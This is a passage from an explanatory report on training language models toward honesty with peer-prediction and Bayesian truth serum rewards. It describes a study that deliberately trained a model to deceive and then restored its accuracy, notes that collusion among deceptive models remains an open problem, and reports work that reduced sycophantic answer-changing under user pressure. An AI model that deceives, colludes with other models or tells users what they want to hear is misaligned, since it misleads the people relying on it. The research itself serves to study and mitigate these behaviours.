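$$\ln P(\text{other answer}\mid\text{this answer})-\ln P(\text{other answer})$$

Training an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive lowered its accuracy. Then training it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this second round of training worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

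Four copies of one model gave the answers, and only one was told to deceive, so agreement with the others mostly favoured the truth. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion among deceptive models as an open problem. The same training had little effect on models that had not been made deceptive, which suggests that it restores honesty without adding knowledge.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Bayesian truth serum to train a model not to tell users what they want to hear. For each true-or-false question, they sampled several answers from the model, each with a prediction of what the others would be, and used the serum's scores as rewards. Training cut how often the model changed its answer under pressure from a user from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. These results were at least as good as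 those from training on the correct answers.

Drawing every answer from one model matters less here, because the aim is to recover what that model believes, whether or not it is true. The theory of honest equilibria may not explain the result, however. Mytsyk and colleagues tried three other mechanisms under which honesty is also an equilibrium, and only one of them reduced the problem. That mechanism and the truth serum both give a higher reward for rarer answers. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this higher reward produced the improvement, based on four mechanisms and one data set.
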